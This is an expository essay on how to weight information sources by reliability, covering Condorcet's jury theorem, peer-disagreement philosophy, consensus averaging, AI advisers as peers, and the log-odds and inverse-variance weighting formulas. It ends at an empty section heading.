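# Weighting information sources by reliability: theory, evidence and limits for machine agents

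## What it means to weight a source

Weighting sources by reliability means counting a report for more when its source is more likely to be right. Judges do this with witnesses, doctors do it with diagnostic tests, and software agents now do it with the output of other software agents. The mathematical study of such weighting began in 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet asked how likely the majority of a tribunal is to decide correctly. Scholars largely forgot his work until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the 1950s. The study has since spread into political science, philosophy, economics and computer science.

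A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. An agent has to answer a yes-or-no question with only five sources to go on, and it initially considers both answers equally likely. On questions of this kind, two of the sources are right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five agree on only about 18% of questions, so the agent usually has to deal with conflicting answers. It could follow one of the better sources, go with the majority, or do something in between. The example comes from the political scientist Bernard Grofman and appears in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, a survey of results on group accuracy by Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983).

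A source is any person, instrument or program whose report an agent uses, and the report is the answer the source gives. Reliability, which writers on juries call competence, is the probability that a source's report is correct on a given kind of question. The kind of question matters because a radiologist who reads 95% of all scans correctly may do no better than chance on the ambiguous ones. Similarly, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a model's average score on a benchmark is not its chance of being right about one particular question.

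The direct way to measure reliability is to score a source's past reports against known correct answers, which machine-learning researchers call labels. A weight is a number attached to a source's vote. The agent adds up the weights for "yes" and for "no" and chooses the answer with the larger total. Majority rule gives every source the same weight, while following a single expert gives every other source a weight of zero.

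The assumption about mistakes needs more care. Two good sources will agree most of the time simply because both track the truth, so their reports cannot be independent in the plain sense. What the mathematics needs is conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one source's error carries no information about another's. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the events that sources 1 and 2 are right, and $x$ is the true answer, then

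$$P(R_1 \text{ and } R_2 \mid x) = P(R_1 \mid x)\,P(R_2 \mid x).$$

If the two good sources err independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Preventing the sources from communicating does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of secret ballots. No juror's vote influences another's, but all the jurors heard the same witnesses, and a misleading witness pushes them all the same way.

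### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a simpler group than the five sources. There are exactly two options, one of them correct. An odd number $n$ of sources each vote for one option. All have the same reliability $p$, which is above one half, their errors are independent, and the group follows the majority. Grofman and his co-authors also list even prior odds between the options, an assumption that matters less for the theorem itself than for whether majority rule is the best rule available. The probability that the majority is right is the chance of getting more than half of $n$ biased coin tosses to land the right way:

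$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With three sources of reliability 0.6, the majority is right if exactly two are right (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432) or if all three are (0.6³ = 0.216). The total is 0.648, somewhat better than any of them alone. With five such sources, it is 0.683. By the theorem, the probability $P_n$ that the majority of $n$ sources is right keeps rising as $n$ grows and tends to 1. It rises quickly when the sources are better. Grofman and colleagues note that at a reliability of 0.8, thirteen voters are enough to pass 99%. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes settles near each source's reliability $p$, which is more than half. If $p$ is less than half, $P_n$ tends to 0 as more sources are added.

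The restriction to two options can be relaxed. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, describes a later extension to several options, in which the option with the most votes wins. A source then only has to pick the correct option more often than it picks any particular wrong one, even if it is right less than half the time.

The theorem's promise of near-certainty is much harder to defend. Suppose a large population of sources answers two kinds of question. On three quarters of the questions, the available evidence points the right way and each source is right with probability 0.8. On the remaining quarter, the evidence misleads and each source is right with probability 0.2. The majority becomes almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so its accuracy levels off at 75%.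 Applying the theorem to the sources' average reliability of 0.65 would wrongly predict a nearly infallible majority, because their errors are independent within each kind of question but strongly dependent when the two kinds are pooled.

In general, describing the circumstances in more detail makes conditional independence more believable, but makes it less believable that every source is more accurate than a coin flip in every circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two premises are almost never justified together, and that the defensible claim is the more modest one that larger groups of similar sources do better, up to a limit set by the evidence they share.

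### When the sources are unequal

The formula above assumes that all sources are equally reliable, so it does not apply to these five. The majority's accuracy is still easy to calculate by considering how many of the good sources are right and, in each case, how many of the weaker ones must also be right to form a majority.

| Good sources right | Chance | Weaker sources needed | Chance | Product |
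|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | At least one of three | 0.936 | 0.758 |
| One | 0.18 | At least two of three | 0.648 | 0.117 |
| Neither | 0.01 | All three | 0.216 | 0.002 |

Adding these products shows that a majority of all five sources is right 87.7% of the time, while either good source alone is right 90% of the time. Adding the three other sources therefore makes the agent less accurate than if it had asked only one good source, even though each of the three is independent of the rest and right more than half the time.

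The damage comes from the 5.2% of questions on which both good sources are right but the three weaker ones are all wrong and outvote them. The weaker sources are right and outvote two wrong good sources on only 0.2% of questions.

Adding sources can also make the majority less accurate. With the two good sources and one weaker one, the majority is right 91.8% of the time, more often than any member. With three weaker sources, its accuracy drops to 87.7%, and with seven it reaches a low of about 86.4%. Accuracy then rises, but the majority doesn't beat a single good source again until there are twenty-three weaker ones. Karge (2026) makes this point in *Bridging Dependence*, noting that accuracy no longer improves steadily with group size once competences differ.

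The long-run half of the theorem is more robust. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that with independent votes the majority's accuracy still approaches certainty as the group grows if average reliability is above one half, however much individual reliabilities vary. The average has to stay clear of one half as sources are added. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that if each new source is less reliable than the last and reliabilities fall towards one half fast enough, the majority's accuracy can fall towards one half too. A result about very large groups also guarantees little to an agent with three sources. Owen and colleagues give an example with one source that is always right and two that are each right 28% of the time. Their average reliability is 0.52, but the majority is right on only 48% of questions.

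Giving every source an equal vote still makes sense when an agent doesn't know which sources are more reliable. Berend and Sapir's *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem* proves that if every source is right more than half the time, the majority of a randomly chosen odd-sized subset becomes more accurate as the subset grows. In the five-source problem, a source picked at random is right 72% of the time, the majority of three random sources is right 81.5% of the time, and the majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time. An agent that cannot tell the good sources from the weak ones should therefore poll them all, and it has reason to weight them unequally only when it can tell them apart at least roughly.

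An agent that can tell the stronger sources from the weaker ones can weight their votes instead of counting them all equally or relying on a single source. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that the same five sources reach 92.7% accuracy with suitable unequal weights, so the weaker sources do contribute something when their votes count for less.

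### What a weight can depend on

In practice, three things matter equally in weighting a source: how often it is right, whether its errors overlap with those of the other sources, and how well these two facts are known. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates all three. It tested fifteen language models on 305 multiple-choice questions, scored against an answer key. The best model got 90.5% right and the worst 57.7%, a spread close to that of the five-source problem.

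A majority vote of the fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best model. Unequal reliability alone cannot explain this, because the models' average accuracy was about 75%, and fifteen independent sources at that level would produce a correct majority roughly 98% of the time. The models' errors also overlapped. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A source that repeats other sources' mistakes adds little even if its own record is excellent, and a formula that uses only individual records will give it too much weight.

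Sources whose errors partly overlap can still produce a useful vote. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers, all built on the same underlying model, to sort speakers at city council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were shared with neither of the others, and the majority vote was more accurate than any of the three.

Weighting also depends on how well the reliabilities are known. In the Colombian test, the models ranked second to fourth scored 86.9%, 85.9% and 85.6%, and 305 questions were too few to separate them statistically. Most agents have far shorter records to work from. On a record of ten questions, a source with reliability 0.6 will get nine or more right almost 5% of the time. With three such sources, the chance that at least one looks as good as a 0.9 source is about 13%. An agent that then gives that source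 a large weight makes its own judgement worse. Where no record exists, Shapley and Grofman suggest that experts could rate one another and combine the ratings, but the agent would then need to know how reliable the raters are.

Uncertainty about reliability also changes how to read a vote. If an agent knows that all its sources have reliability 0.6 and err independently, only the margin matters. A 2–0 vote and a 51–49 vote each make the leading answer about 69% likely. Romeijn and Atkinson's *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* instead treats competence as unknown and updates the estimate of it from the vote itself. The size of the jury then matters as well as the margin, because a near-even split among a hundred voters is a sign that none of them knows much.

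However, disagreement alone is poor evidence that something has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculated that in a panel of twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest on about 61% of questions, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. An agent that marked down every source that dissented would soon be penalizing reliable sources for chance errors.

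### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof establishes only what follows from its premises. The 87.7% figure is certain for five independent sources with the stated reliabilities, but it is useless as a prediction about five newspapers that all rewrite the same agency story. Philosophical arguments address the earlier question of what it is reasonable to believe about a source's reliability, particularly when the only sign that a source is unreliable is that it disagrees with the person judging it.

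Simulation helps where the algebra becomes too hard. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, derived results for voters who can each consult anyone, then simulated more realistic networks in which people consult only their neighbours. Networks dominated by a few highly connected members produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities. That finding assumes that voters imitate or contradict whomever they meet and never weigh reasons. Real people might behave differently, which laboratory experiments can test. Experimenters who set the questions know all the correct answers and can vary one thing at a time, but the tasks are short and the stakes small.

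Forecasting records come from professionals whose predictions have real stakes, which laboratory experiments lack. However, the outcomes needed to score forecasts arrive slowly, and researchers cannot rerun a recession with different weights. Language models are much quicker to test because a researcher can store thousands of answers and try many voting rules on them. The results are specific to the models and questions tested, and new models replace the tested ones within months.

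Deployed systems also have contributors who know that sources are weighted and may try to raise their own weights. These systems tend to lack known correct answers, and without these an operator can show that weighting changed the outcome but not that it made the outcome more accurate.

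## Philosophical arguments about disagreement between peers

An agent can see that another source disagrees with it even when it doesn't know the right answer. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have argued about how much disagreement alone should change someone's mind. In their standard case, two epistemic peers have thought about the same question and reached opposite conclusions. Two people are epistemic peers, roughly, if they are equally well placed to get the answer right.

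Writers define peers in different ways. Gary Gutting, who coined the term, used it in 1982 for people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Thomas Kelly later added the requirement that peers have had the same exposure to the evidence and arguments. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, instead defines peers by expected accuracy. Someone counts a friend as a peer on a question if they think the two of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it.

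The definitions often pick out the same people. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, defines peers as people in an equally good position on a question and infers that they are equally likely to be right. But an economist may think a colleague clever, honest and well informed and still expect the colleague to be wrong whenever they disagree about inflation. Elga's definition is more useful for setting weights because intelligence matters there only as a sign of accuracy. It also applies to sources without intellectual virtues, such as thermometers.

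### The equal weight view

Suppose two friends who consider each other equally good at judging close finishes watch a horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. On Elga's equal weight view, each should now think it 50% likely that they are right. The general rule is that people should trust each party as much as they would have, in advance, on learning that the two would disagree:

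$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{I am right}) = P_{\text{prior}}(\text{I am right} \mid \text{we disagree, in circumstances } C).$$

The prior is what a person thinks of both parties' abilities after setting aside the reasoning on each side of the disputed question, and it need not be an opinion from an earlier time. The circumstances $C$ include anything the person has learned about how the disagreement arose, except that reasoning. Suppose one friend knows that the other can't think straight in hot weather, and would have been 80% confident of being the one who is right if they disagreed on a hot day. When they do disagree on a hot day, that friend should be 80% confident of being right.

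So despite its name, the rule doesn't tell anyone to treat all advisers equally. With two possible answers, independent errors and reliabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first source's chance of being right once the two disagree is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}.$$

When the 0.9 and 0.6 sources in the five-source example disagree, the probability that the more reliable one is right is 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. An agent of reliability 0.6 should therefore conclude that it is probably wrong when it disagrees with one of reliability 0.9.

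Elga's main argument is about people who favour their own judgement. Suppose two friends judge a long series of races and compare notes, but never learn who won. Neither has any prior reason to think themselves the better judge, yet one could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, that friend should expect to have been right in about seventy and, treating the races as independent, should be more than 99.99% sure of having the better record. But nobody has checked a single result, and the other friend could use the same races to reach the opposite conclusion. Elga calls this absurd. An agent risks the same error whenever it judges sources by whether they agree with what it already believes.

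Critics reply that equal weight would leave people with almost no convictions, since most political and philosophical positions have intelligent opponents. Elga answers that such opponents are often not peers in the relevant sense. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls and whether rights matter much in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these related questions, so even after setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too.

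This lets Ann judge Beth less reliable based on views that Beth also disputes. Elga defends this by arguing that if Ann set all those views aside as well, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen doubts that she would have none, because she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments.

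### Setting aside the disputed reasoning

Christensen calls the underlying principle Independence. It requires people to set aside the reasoning behind their own opinion about a claim when deciding how much another person's opinion about it should count. Without some such rule, a novice could dismiss many experts by reasoning that the claim is true, so the experts must be wrong to deny it.

The requirement seems right in an everyday case. Two friends split a restaurant bill with a 20% tip and work out their shares in their heads. They have done this many times, and when they checked past disagreements with a calculator, each was right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other gets $45. The first friend can't reasonably argue that the answer is $43 and so the second must have made a mistake. Even philosophers who reject the general view typically concede that the two answers are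 about equally likely to be right.

The case for moving towards a peer's answer looks weaker if one friend has worked out the shares of a bill on paper, checked the sum several times on a calculator and got $43 every time, while the other reports doing the same and getting $45. Many people feel that the first friend should hardly budge, and Christensen argues that this doesn't require trusting the disputed calculation. Two people who really used such a reliable method would almost never get different answers, so one of them is probably joking, lying, drunk or only pretending to check. The first friend can rule out most of these possibilities in their own case but not in the other's. This reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43, and the friend could have worked it out before the bill arrived.

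A harder problem arises when someone disputes nearly everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who insists that almost everyone is deluded, which leaves his listener with few undisputed beliefs from which to assess him. If people must give way unless they have independent evidence that they are more reliable, the listener has to take the man seriously. Christensen prefers a rule on which people give way to the extent that they have good independent evidence that the other person is as reliable as they are. Under this rule, an unknown source has little influence on an agent that already has an opinion until the agent finds some evidence that the source is reliable.

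Philosophers still disagree about how to word Independence. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's version and proposes one that avoids them.

### Counting the original evidence

Elga and Christensen both assess people without asking whether they actually reasoned well this time. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks this leaves out too much. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which makes a claim 20% likely. One reasons well and arrives at 0.2, while the other reasons badly and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, and the evidence plays no part in the calculation. The problem is worse if both misread evidence against a claim, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They settle on 0.8, and it is hard to believe that meeting each other has made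 0.8 reasonable.

On Kelly's total evidence view, what people should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and everyone's opinions about it. The good reasoner should move up from 0.2, but not as far as 0.5. How far depends on how strong the original evidence is and how many peers have assessed it independently. With enough peers, their opinions can outweigh the original evidence.

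The two views agree when reports are the only information available. In one of Kelly's examples, two people read 68 and 72 degrees off thermometers that have been equally reliable in the past, and neither has any reason to prefer their own reading. An agent that sees only other agents' answers is in much the same position. The views differ for an agent that can also examine the evidence behind those answers.

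Christensen replies that splitting the difference doesn't make the two reasoners equally rational. The bad reasoner had another reason to change his opinion, the evidence he misread, and a rule for responding to disagreement can't be expected to repair every earlier mistake. Christensen also distinguishes participants from onlookers. An onlooker who already gives the claim a probability of 0.2, and then hears one opinion of 0.2 and one of 0.8, should end up below 0.5. The good reasoner has only one outside opinion to consider, because she can't use her own opinion to check itself.

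Kelly also denies that the racetrack argument refutes the total evidence view, because that view does not require people to favour themselves in every disagreement. Kelly argues that disagreement can sometimes justify no longer treating someone as a peer, as when a fellow student seems sensible at the first seminar and then argues badly all term. Christensen accepts that repeated disagreement can justify this change, but shows that Independence allows it.

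In his model, 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1%, from a careless publisher, are 1% accurate. A reader has excellent reason to think hers is a good one. A stranger's almanac then contradicts it on one fact. If each fact has two possible answers and errors are independent, there is a 20% chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one, and the reader's own is only 60% likely to be right on that fact. If the two almanacs also disagree on the next fact she looks up, the chance that the stranger's is bad rises to 86%, and a third contradiction in a row raises it above 99%. She can then go back to trusting her own almanac on all three facts. But this works only because she had a separate reason to trust her copy, such as the publisher's name. If she knew only that bad almanacs are rare, she could infer from the contradictions that one of the two was probably bad, but not which one.

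Kelly's view is probably the better account of what an ideal reasoner would believe, but it is incomplete as a procedure. Someone who has misread the evidence may feel just as sure as someone who has read it correctly, so neither can simply follow an instruction to side with whoever reasoned better. They can still recheck the evidence, and the equal weight view doesn't make that pointless.

Philosophers call positions like Elga's and Christensen's conciliatory. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that a conciliatory view probably follows if evidence of one's own fallibility should affect one's beliefs about the original question, but that whether it should is still unsettled.

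### Where the reliability estimate comes from

All three positions depend on an estimate of how reliable the parties are. Elga's rule uses it as the prior probability, and Christensen's requirement restricts what may go into it. Kelly needs it to decide how strongly a peer's opinion counts as evidence. None of them explains in general how to make this estimate, and Elga sets the question aside as too large and too dependent on the subject matter.

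The examples in these arguments suggest some ways to estimate a peer's reliability. The friends at the restaurant have a record of past disagreements that they settled with a calculator, which is the best kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on either person's reasoning. Training, sobriety and a publisher's reputation are less direct evidence. Ann bases her estimate of Beth's reliability on her own opinions about related questions, so the estimate is useful to Ann but unlikely to persuade Beth. Kelly notes that track records are much easier to find in weather forecasting than in metaphysics. The arguments therefore give definite numbers mainly for questions similar to ones that someone has already been able to check.

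### Averaging until everyone agrees

A group might try to get around this by letting its members decide how much to trust one another. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a model of this kind in 1974, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed a related one in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981). Each member divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, including themselves. Everyone then replaces their opinion with their own weighted average of all the opinions, and the group repeats this until the opinions stop changing.

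DeGroot's model describes how a group might come to agree by averaging its members' opinions. Lehrer and Wagner argue that rational people are committed to this averaging, because anyone who refuses is in effect giving the others a weight of zero, and so treating the judgement of people they claim to respect as worthless.

Suppose A gives a weight of 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to B, while B gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to itself. A begins by thinking a claim 90% likely and B by thinking it 30% likely. In each round,

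$$a_{\text{new}} = 0.8a + 0.2b, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = 0.4a + 0.6b.$$

| Round | A's opinion | B's opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.674 | 0.038 |

Each round shrinks the gap to 40% of its previous size, so the opinions converge. Substituting the two equations shows that $\tfrac{2}{3}a + \tfrac{1}{3}b$ stays the same in every round. It starts at 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so both opinions must converge to 0.7. A has twice as much influence as B because B gives A twice the weight that A gives B.

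Agreement isn't guaranteed. If A and B each gave all their weight to their own opinion, neither would change, and if each gave it all to the other's, they would swap opinions forever. DeGroot proved that the group will converge if, after some number of rounds, at least one member's starting opinion influences everyone's current opinion.

The consensus depends only on the weights and the starting opinions, so A and B would reach 0.7 even if the claim were false. The weights also need not reflect reliability, so a member can gain influence just by giving more weight to its own opinion. If A raised its weight on itself from 0.8 to 0.95 without learning anything new, its share of the influence would grow from two thirds to eight ninths, and the consensus would rise to about 0.83.

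Repeated averaging also counts some opinions twice. After one round, B's opinion of 0.54 already includes part of A's original 0.9, so when A averages again it counts some of its own opinion a second time. Lehrer and Wagner allow the weights to change between rounds to reflect how well members judge one another's reliability. This gives the later rounds a purpose, but such judgements are even harder to check.

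Averaging can also go wrong in a single step. Christensen describes someone who is 92% confident of a claim and learns that a peer is 91% confident. Averaging would lower their confidence to 91.5%, although finding that a peer agrees should raise it. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) argues that several obvious ways of turning equal weight into a formula are untenable. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) argues that the result of Elga's version can depend on whether a person applies the rule before or after taking other evidence into account.

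### AI systems as peers

Whether an AI system can be an epistemic peer depends a good deal on the definition. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, note that one can hardly apply intelligence and freedom from bias to AI systems without misdescribing them. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, agrees that such human-centred terms don't literally fit, but observes that the systems can act much like peers and proposes using the terms only within a model. Elga's definition avoids most of this difficulty because it only requires a system to be as likely as its user to be right when the two disagree.

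That can still be hard to establish. In an invented case from Pozzi and colleagues, a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor recommends monitoring without treatment. They are working from different evidence, because the system has compared the patient's data with those of similar patients, while the doctor has heard the patient describe bad experiences with blood thinners. Accuracy is also harder to define for a treatment recommendation than for a diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that deferring to the system, overruling it and asking a second doctor can each be appropriate, but that none works as a general rule.

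Some systems may be superiors rather than peers. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that users should treat a more reliable system's output as one reason among others, though normally a strong one. Lange rejects the view that the output should replace the user's own reasons entirely because mixing in a worse judgement risks lowering accuracy. In Lange's view, users should defer by default, but reconsider when a question falls outside the system's validated domain, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when they have evidence that the system probably overlooked, or when a comparably reliable authority disagrees.

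The reliabilities from the five-source example support Lange on one point. A user of reliability 0.6 who consults a system of reliability 0.9 should always adopt the system's answer on a two-option question. If their errors are independent, however, that answer is 93% likely to be right when the user had reached it too and 86% likely when the user had not. A user who discards their own opinion loses this information. Lange's exception for conflicting authorities does not solve the original problem, because a user faced with two comparably reliable systems that disagree must still decide how much weight to give each.

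## Proofs for independent sources of known reliability

If an agent knows how reliable its sources are and that they err independently, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weight to give each. The derivation is short enough to give in full.

### The log-odds weight

Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and source $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever of them is true. If the answer is yes, the source votes yes with probability $p_i$. If the answer is no, it votes yes only by mistake, with probability $1-p_i$. By Bayes' rule, a yes vote therefore multiplies the odds on yes by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a no vote divides them by the same number. Conditional independence lets the agent multiply these factors together. If $Y$ is the set of sources that vote yes and $N$ the set that vote no,

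$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})}=\prod_{i\in Y}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i\in N}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\ln(\text{odds on yes})=\sum_{i\in Y}w_i-\sum_{i\in N}w_i,\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The agent should answer yes when the result is positive. This rule picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, so no other rule based on the votes can be right more often.

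Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, published this rule for group decisions. Shapley and Grofman published it two years later, with a proof Shapley had found in 1979, and then learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already had the same mathematics. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, trace it to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on hypothesis testing. Machine-learning researchers call the rule naive Bayes.

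| Reliability | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

In the five-source problem, the two good sources get weights of 2.20 each and the three weaker ones 0.41 each. The weaker sources' weights add up to 1.22, so they can't outvote the good sources when those agree. When the good sources disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the other three decides. The agent is right when both good sources are right (0.81), or when exactly one is right and at least two of the weaker sources are right (0.18 × 0.648 = 0.117). Its accuracy is therefore 92.7%, compared with 87.7% for simple majority and 90% for one good source.

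The agent can use the same sums to work out how confident to be. If the two good sources say yes and the other three say no, the odds on yes are 81/3.375, or 24 to 1, even though most sources say no. If the good sources split and the weaker ones divide two to one, the leading answer is only 60% likely.

The weights needn't be exact. Shapley and Grofman point out that weights of 0.26 for each good source and 0.16 for each of the others would produce the same decision every time, as would 0.47 and 0.02. *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) lists seven weighted rules for five voters ranked by ability, and every other set of weights gives the same decisions as one of the seven. An agent can therefore misjudge its sources somewhat and still reach the best decision.

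A simpler weight, such as the amount by which reliability exceeds one half, would also work here, but it fails when one source is nearly perfect. Berend and Kontorovich consider a source that is always right alongside two that are right slightly more than 75% of the time. Under the simpler weights, the two together outweigh the perfect source, so the weighted vote is wrong whenever both of them are wrong, which happens on about one question in sixteen. The log-odds weight of a perfect source is infinite, so the other two can't outweigh it. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that one sixteenth is the most accuracy the simpler weights can lose.

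### When one source outweighs the rest

A source's log-odds weight depends only on its own reliability, because each source contributes a separate factor to the odds. Its power to affect the decision also depends on the other sources' weights. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three sources with reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, whose weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The first two weights add up to less than the third, so the best rule is to follow the third source every time. This is right 70% of the time, compared with 67% for a simple majority. If the first source's reliability improves to 0.65, its weight rises to 0.62, and any two sources outweigh the remaining one. Simple majority then becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 72%, although the other two sources' weights haven't changed.

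Even sources that never change the decision are useful, because they show how likely it is to be right. In the original trio, the third source's answer is 81% likely to be right if the other two agree with it and 56% likely if they both disagree. An agent can use this difference to decide whether to run a further check.

In general, the best source should decide alone when its odds of being right exceed the product of all the others' odds. A source of reliability 0.9 has odds of 9, while five sources of reliability 0.6 have combined odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The better source therefore outweighs all five, but six would outweigh it, with combined odds of about 11.4.

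Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, calculated how often the most reliable source should decide alone if abilities vary at random. When log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, the probability is $n/2^{n-1}$ for $n$ sources, which is 75% for three sources, 31% for five and under 4% for nine. If reliabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the probability for five sources is 20%. Simple majority is the best rule for only 1% or 2% of five-member panels, depending on the distribution. These figures measure how often each rule is exactly the best, not how much accuracy an agent would lose by using another.

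A source that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight. At a reliability of 0.3 the weight is −0.85, so a "yes" from this source is as good a reason to answer "no" as a "no" from a source of reliability 0.7. The least useful source has a reliability of 0.5, because its votes carry no information.

### Uneven odds and several options

If one answer is more likely than the other at the start, the agent adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the total. A 90% prior probability of no counts as much as a no vote from a source of reliability 0.9. The sources' weights stay the same.

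For equally reliable sources, this means requiring a special majority. Suppose the prior odds favour the status quo by 9 to 1 and every source has reliability 0.6. Each vote by which change leads multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The lead must be at least six votes, because 1.5⁵ is less than 9 and 1.5⁶ is more. With ten sources, the agent needs an 8–2 vote, but with a hundred, 53–47 is enough. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derive the best special majority from the prior bias, the voters' ability and the size of the group. A fixed two-thirds rule can therefore be right for one committee and much too strict for a larger one.

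Some sources are better at recognizing one answer than the other. A medical test might detect 95% of cases of a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear only 60% of healthy people (its specificity). Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, give the rule for such sources, which comes from Bayes' rule in the same way:

$$\text{yes adds } \ln\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}},\qquad \text{no adds } \ln\frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}.$$

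For this test, a positive result adds 0.87 and a negative one subtracts 2.48. The test's overall accuracy doesn't show that its negative results are far more informative than its positive ones.

With more than two options, Shapley and Grofman suggest a series of pairwise choices, and they warn that the choice of procedure can affect accuracy. Bayes' rule also gives a direct answer. Suppose there are $k$ equally likely options and each source, when wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the $k-1$ wrong ones. A vote for an option then multiplies its odds against any other option by $p_i$ divided by $(1-p_i)/(k-1)$, so the weight becomes

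$$w_i=\ln\frac{(k-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

This weight is positive whenever the source beats random guessing, so with four options a source that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.69. Extra options also narrow the relative gap between the weights of good and weak sources. With four options, reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give weights of 3.30 and 1.50, so three weaker sources that agree outweigh one good source that disagrees. With two options, it would take six. Three independent sources rarely pick the same one of three wrong options by chance, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be on a yes-or-no question.

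That advantage disappears if sources are especially likely to choose one particular wrong option. The agent then needs to know how often each source gives each report under each possible truth. For each source, it adds to every option's total the logarithm of the probability that the source would give its report if that option were true.

### Numerical estimates

For quantities such as temperatures or prices, the size of a source's typical error takes the place of its chance of being right. Suppose source $i$ reports the true value plus an error that averages zero and has variance $\sigma_i^2$, and that the errors are independent. A weighted average whose weights $a_i$ add up to 1 has an error variance of $\sum a_i^2\sigma_i^2$. Moving a tiny amount of weight $\varepsilon$ from source $j$ to source $i$ changes this variance by about $2\varepsilon(a_i\sigma_i^2-a_j\sigma_j^2)$. At the minimum,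 no such move can help, so $a_i\sigma_i^2$ must be the same for every source. It follows that

$$a_i=\frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},\qquad \text{combined variance}=\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Suppose Kelly's first thermometer, which reads 68 degrees, has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 degree, and the second, which reads 72, has a typical error of 2 degrees. Their variances are 1 and 4, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The best estimate is 68.8 degrees, with a typical error of 0.89 degrees. A plain average would have a typical error of 1.12 degrees, worse than the first thermometer alone.

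A poor numerical source keeps a small positive weight, so it always moves the estimate a little, whereas a poor voter may never change a decision. The agent should subtract any known bias from a source before averaging. Inverse-variance weights give the best weighted average whatever the shape of the errors. When errors follow a normal distribution and the agent has no prior information, they also give the best estimate of any kind, as measured by average squared error.

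### Probability judgements

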